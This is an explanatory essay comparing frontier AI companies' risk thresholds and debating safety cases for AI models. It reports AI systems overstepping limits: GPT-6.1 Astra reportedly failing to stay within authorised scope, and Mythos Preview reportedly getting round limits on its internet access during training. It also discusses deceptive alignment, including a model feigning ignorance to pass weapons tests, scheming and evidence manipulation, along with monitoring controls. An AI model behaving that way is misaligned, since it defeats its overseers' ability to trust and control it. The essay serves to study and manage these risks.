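Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly does not adopt the definition in California's SB 53. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but might not be under Anthropic's policy, so "low catastrophic risk" may mean different things in different documents.

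### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets thresholds for extra precautions. The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Threshold | A model reaches it when… | The company then… |
|---|---|---|
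| Anthropic: weapons | It could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Maintains filters, access controls and security, and extends them for new weapons |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Reports on its capabilities, its propensities, the monitoring and the overall risk |
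| Anthropic: automated research | It could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Logs all critical development work, assesses alignment systematically and gets an outside review |
| OpenAI: High | It could make existing routes to severe harm easier, through biology and chemistry, hacking or AI that improves itself | Adds sufficient safeguards before release |
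| OpenAI: Critical | It could open up new routes to severe harm in the same areas | Adds safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | It could greatly help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, or speed up AI research | Tightens security and reviews a safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind: instrumental reasoning (exploratory) | It could get round basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Monitors its written reasoning |

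None of these thresholds depends on a model's propensity to misbehave. Even Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems" depends on what a model could do with the trust and access it has been given. A model that writes much of Anthropic's training code could reach the threshold even with perfect results in every alignment test. A malicious chatbot would not reach it without access to something important.

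Propensity matters once a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer then make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage. At first, the developer may be able to argue that the model isn't capable enough. Later it will probably need several other reasons combined: that the model's access is restricted, that it couldn't do irreversible damage unnoticed, that the company monitors it, and that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Good alignment results provide only the last of these four reasons. OpenAI's framework similarly lets a developer cite a model's reliable values or obedience as a safeguard, alongside monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

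Beginning with capability makes sense because tests can miss bad aims, especially if the model recognises the tests, so a company that waited for signs of misalignment might act too late. But capability thresholds overlook less capable models that behave badly. Flattering users, for example, doesn't count towards a biological weapons threshold, so companies need other rules for it.

Once research is automated, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis that shows whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic therefore wants developers to take an unusual extra precaution and consider carefully whether a model has manipulated the evidence about itself.

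Reaching a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it did in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strong argument against sabotage is a recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but under the current policy the company can reach its own threshold for misaligned systems, fail to make the argument and still comply as long as it reports the risk.

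OpenAI's rules may change too. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite them after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dealt with a dangerous capability in one model and unreliable behaviour in the next. *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

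Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A company can often deal with a dangerous capability by limiting who may use it. If criminals might ask for help with an attack, the company can refuse such requests from the public but allow them from vetted security experts. Limiting access works less well for a model that exceeds its instructions, because it might do so for any user. It might change the settings of a whole server when a user asks it to repair one file, and a filter on requests wouldn't prevent this because the request was harmless.

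The second decision also shows that poor alignment can delay a release, even though OpenAI's thresholds measure capability. Capability still mattered, because straying from instructions is much more dangerous in a model that may be able to break into well-defended systems.

### Arguing that a model is safe

Safety cases are meant to help decide whether the precautions are good enough once a model has reached a threshold. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to British industry. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, regulators stopped relying only on detailed rules, and from 1965 the operators of nuclear plants had to argue, with evidence, that their plants were safe. Similar requirements followed for offshore oil and the railways after disasters in those industries, and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of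 2017.

This approach suits industries that change faster than their rules, which helps explain its appeal to people who work on AI. Since 2024, researchers have written sketches of safety cases for frontier models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the first papers, and the British government's AI Security Institute built on it. Some sketches argue that a model can't help with a serious cyberattack, while others argue that the people in charge could keep even a hostile model under control.

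In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this work for using the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. All three are at the University of York, which has a long history of research on traditional safety cases, and Habli is also the lead author of the BIG paper.

Their main objection is that the AI researchers argue from tests at the end of development. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first drawings onwards, and tests, such as checking how an engine copes with birds, are only one part of the argument for its safety. In their sketches, the AI researchers tend to conclude that a finished model is safe to release because nobody has found anything seriously wrong with it.

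Many dangers depend on decisions made before a model is finished. Before training, a developer can remove information about weapons from the data. It can also decide whether to build a model that reasons in a form people can't read, which might make the model more capable but would make deception harder to detect. If the developer doesn't consider these dangers until the model is finished, it may have to choose between accepting them and throwing away months of work.

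Feakins and colleagues also find gaps within the arguments. One template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. If a model failed 200 hacking tests, for example, that would support the claim only if the tests were hard enough, resembled real attacks and drew out the model's full ability. A proper safety case would state these assumptions so that critics could challenge them.

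They also think the sketches cover too few hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but misalignment can do lesser harm. Sycophancy, for example, can reinforce prejudice or damage someone's mental health.

### Deceptive alignment and weapons

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case as a diagram, starting from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe in its operating context. Below this claim are two dangers: the model giving people hazardous CBRN material, and deceptive alignment, in which the model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones.

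For each danger, the developer must show that it has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the CBRN branch, it could remove weapons information from the training data, train the model not to reveal any it still learns, check users' identities before giving them full access, and monitor the answers after release. In the branch on deceptive alignment, it could train the model so that its written reasoning matches how it reaches its answers, examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises tests, monitor it with a second model, and look for unfaithful reasoning after release.

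The diagram is based on the usual routine of removing hazards or reducing their risk, after which someone with the authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) from over 10% to under 1%. A manager still has to accept the remaining cases openly or pay for more protection, and the safety case should record that choice.

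The sketch is a helpful checklist, but it doesn't show that any model is safe because it has placeholders such as "X%" where results should go. Feakins and colleagues also call deceptive alignment a "hazardous event", which fits badly with the definitions they take from Guide 51. A model can have a deceptive aim for months without acting on it, just as the self-driving car still has its trouble with fog while parked. The aim is a hazard, and the hazardous event would be something like sabotaging a safety test. The distinction matters because a developer might be unable to remove the aim but still be able to prevent the sabotage.

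A larger problem is that the two branches depend on each other. A deceptively aligned model may pretend not to know how to make a weapon, which would make the test results in the CBRN branch look better than they should. The developer has to determine first whether the model is deceptive, or at least explain why the CBRN results would hold even if the model were trying to mislead the testers.

### What the criticised researchers can answer

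Clymer and colleagues had already said that they were focusing on deployment decisions and that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute discussed steps during development and suggested a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues reply that splitting up the case hides the connections between the stages. That worry is reasonable, but a developer could address it by linking the separate cases.

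Some of this research does argue from how a model was trained. In the safety case sketch based on debate, the developer trains the model by having copies of it point out flaws in each other's answers in front of a judge. The developer then argues that the model has become good at debate, that doing well at debate requires it to be mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some mistakes. The first two steps are about training. Feakins and colleagues' own diagram includes debate as an example of a control during development, so their criticism fits some of the literature better than the rest.

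The researchers could also question the comparison with aircraft. Engineers can calculate when a wing will break, but a model's design doesn't determine what it learns, so the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. This explains why the sketches rely so much on tests. Development still matters, though, because a developer that can't predict what a model will learn has even more reason to be careful about what it trains the model on.

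Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't appeal to the success of safety cases in other industries unless they use the established methods. But that success is uncertain. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. They also describe how safety cases can turn into paperwork, a danger identified in the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. An AI developer could therefore follow the traditional method exactly and still produce a document that nobody uses.

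Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather have companies publish risk reports than safety cases. He thinks that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, and that safety cases harm people's reasoning. This is plausible, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may not look hard for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Anthropic's policy combines the two approaches. The company publishes reports that estimate the overall risk, as it did for Mythos Preview, and also recommends strong arguments for safety.

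### From the model to its use

Habli and colleagues identify another gap in safety cases for frontier models, which mostly address whether a model has dangerous capabilities without considering the setting where it will be used. Traditional safety cases are about a particular use. A hospital that builds a frontier model into its sepsis treatment needs to know whether the model will recommend the wrong drug for a patient with high blood pressure, and an argument that the model can't help terrorists doesn't show that.

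One proposal is a single overall argument with several parts. The model's developer argues that the model's general capabilities are under control. The organisation that builds a system around the model argues that the whole system is safe, including the staff who check its recommendations. Another part covers trade-offs between safety and other ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness. Evidence about alignment belongs mainly in the developer's part, and a hospital using the model would have to explain why that evidence is relevant to its patients.

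The disagreement extends beyond safety cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the new practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. It adds that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, so frontier developers can't simply adopt those standards.

### A safety case before training continues

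In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before training continues, as well as before release. This would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection, because a developer that finds a weakness in its safety case at that point can still change the data or the rewards. The European code already requires light tests at set points during development, but requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain changes.

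An early safety case is harder to write in one respect, because the developer can't yet test the finished model and has to predict what further training will do. The developer can still make arguments about the training itself, for example that the model can't reach the internet from the computers it is trained on. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to stop Mythos Preview from getting round the limits on its internet access during training.
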